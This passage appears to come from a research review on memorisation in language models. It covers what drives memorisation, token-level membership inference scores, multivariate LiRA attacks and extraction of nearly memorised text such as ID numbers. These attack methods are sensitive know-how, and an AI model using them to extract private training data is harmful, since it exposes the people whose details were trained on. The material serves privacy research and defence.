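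A model can memorise examples more strongly when they are rare in its training data. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues trained models on 2,000 job-application examples, a few of which asked for the applicant's favourite number. The answer was a random four-digit number that appeared nowhere in the application, so a model could only memorise it. The model memorised these numbers far more strongly when the examples made up 1% of the data than when it trained on the same 20 examples alone. Training on the 20 alone stopped after one pass, when validation loss was lowest. In the mixture, the model kept improving on the other 99% for several more passes, and each pass exposed it to the random numbers again.

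Models also memorise more when an answer is hard to work out. In another experiment, the model had to give a code calculated from details in the application. When the rule for calculating the code was simple, the model learned it and memorised almost nothing, but when the rule was too hard to learn, the model linked each code to the applicant's name. Higher learning rates and smaller datasets also increased memorisation, while model size had no consistent effect when training stopped at the lowest validation loss.

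The two-model score can also limit memorisation during training, by adding a penalty whenever the model gives a token much more probability than the model trained on the other half of the records does. In the mixture with 20 random numbers, this penalty reduced the strongest membership signal almost to the level of an untrained model, with very little loss of accuracy. But 20 secrets are too few for precise comparisons, the final model learns from only half of the records, and the researchers did not test an attacker who trains shadow models.

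### Which tokens carry the evidence

A membership score averaged over a whole document can hide a memorised detail. Suppose a 100-token email contains a five-token phone number, and the score is 4 for each of those five tokens and 0 for the rest. The email's average is 0.2, so it would rank below a harmless notice that scores 0.5 on every token.

Tao and Shokri (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Membership Inference for Granular Quantification of Memorization*, therefore score each token separately. Let $p(x\mid\theta)$ be the probability that the target model gives to the actual token $x$, and $p(x)$ the average probability from reference models. The score is

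$$\log\frac{p(x\mid\theta)}{p(x)} + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot)\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid\theta)\big).$$

The first term is large if the target model assigns the token a higher probability than the reference models do. The second is the KL divergence between their predictions over the whole vocabulary.

In one experiment, GPT-2 was fine-tuned on text with labelled, artificial personal information. Membership scores for whole passages correlated only weakly with scores for the private tokens, and at least two of the ten highest-scoring passages contained no private tokens. A passage's overall score is therefore a poor guide to whether its private details are exposed. On average, private tokens scored slightly lower than other tokens, but in news articles, the names of people and artworks had the highest average scores. These two results do not show whether personal information is generally more exposed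 than other text, since one dataset is artificial and many names in the news are already public.

Combining token losses more carefully can also improve attacks on whole passages. LiRA normally adds the losses into one number, as it did in the pretraining experiments. Rossi, Aerni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* that summing discards information, because the losses on nearby tokens tend to rise and fall together from one model to another.

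For example, two tokens' losses might each have a standard deviation of 1 across models, with a correlation of 0.95. If training on the passage lowers only the first loss, by 0.5, the sum of the losses also shifts by 0.5. That shift is hard to detect because the sum has a standard deviation of about 2. The difference between the losses shifts by 0.5 too, but its standard deviation is only 0.32 because the shared variation cancels.

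To use such patterns, Rossi and colleagues replace LiRA's two normal curves with multivariate normal distributions over all the token losses. A 128-token passage requires more than 8,000 variances and covariances, too many to estimate directly from a few shadow models. They therefore pull the estimates towards a simpler structure without correlations, and can use the same covariances for models trained with and without the passage.

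At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, the adapted attack found up to 87.5 times as many members as ordinary LiRA. Ordinary LiRA did little better than guessing, so even the adapted attack probably found only around 1% of members. These experiments used fine-tuned models and a small network trained from scratch, and they measured only membership. Still, they suggest that the AUCs below 0.7 in pretraining reflect the limits of ordinary LiRA, and that other attacks may do better.

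### Text that a model almost reproduces

Tests of reproduction usually give a model the start of a training passage and check whether its most likely continuation matches the rest exactly. Chen and Shokri, in *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization*, show how this can miss text that a model has nearly memorised. Suppose Alice's ID number is 123 456 789, and the model continues "123 456" with "666". If someone corrects the first 6 to 7, the model completes the number with "89". An exact-match test counts this as a failure, although the model needed only one correction.

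Memorisation can be measured by $k$, the number of tokens in a continuation that are not the model's first choice when it is given the correct earlier tokens. If the model reproduces the continuation exactly, $k=0$. About 90% of training sequences were only partly memorised by this measure. The average $k$ was lower for larger models in the Pythia family, and code and mathematics were easier to extract than other text.

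The 90% figure measures reproduction, which does not establish that training on those particular sequences had an effect. A model can predict many tokens in text it has never seen, especially in code, where the syntax leaves few choices.

Their attack tries to separate the two by picking, at each step, the token whose probability is unusually high in the target model compared with a reference model, even if another token is more likely overall. The attacker needs only the probabilities of the top 20 tokens and a suitable reference model, such as a smaller model from the same family. With ten-token continuations, the attack recovered some sequences with $k=1$ or $k=2$ that the usual method missed entirely.
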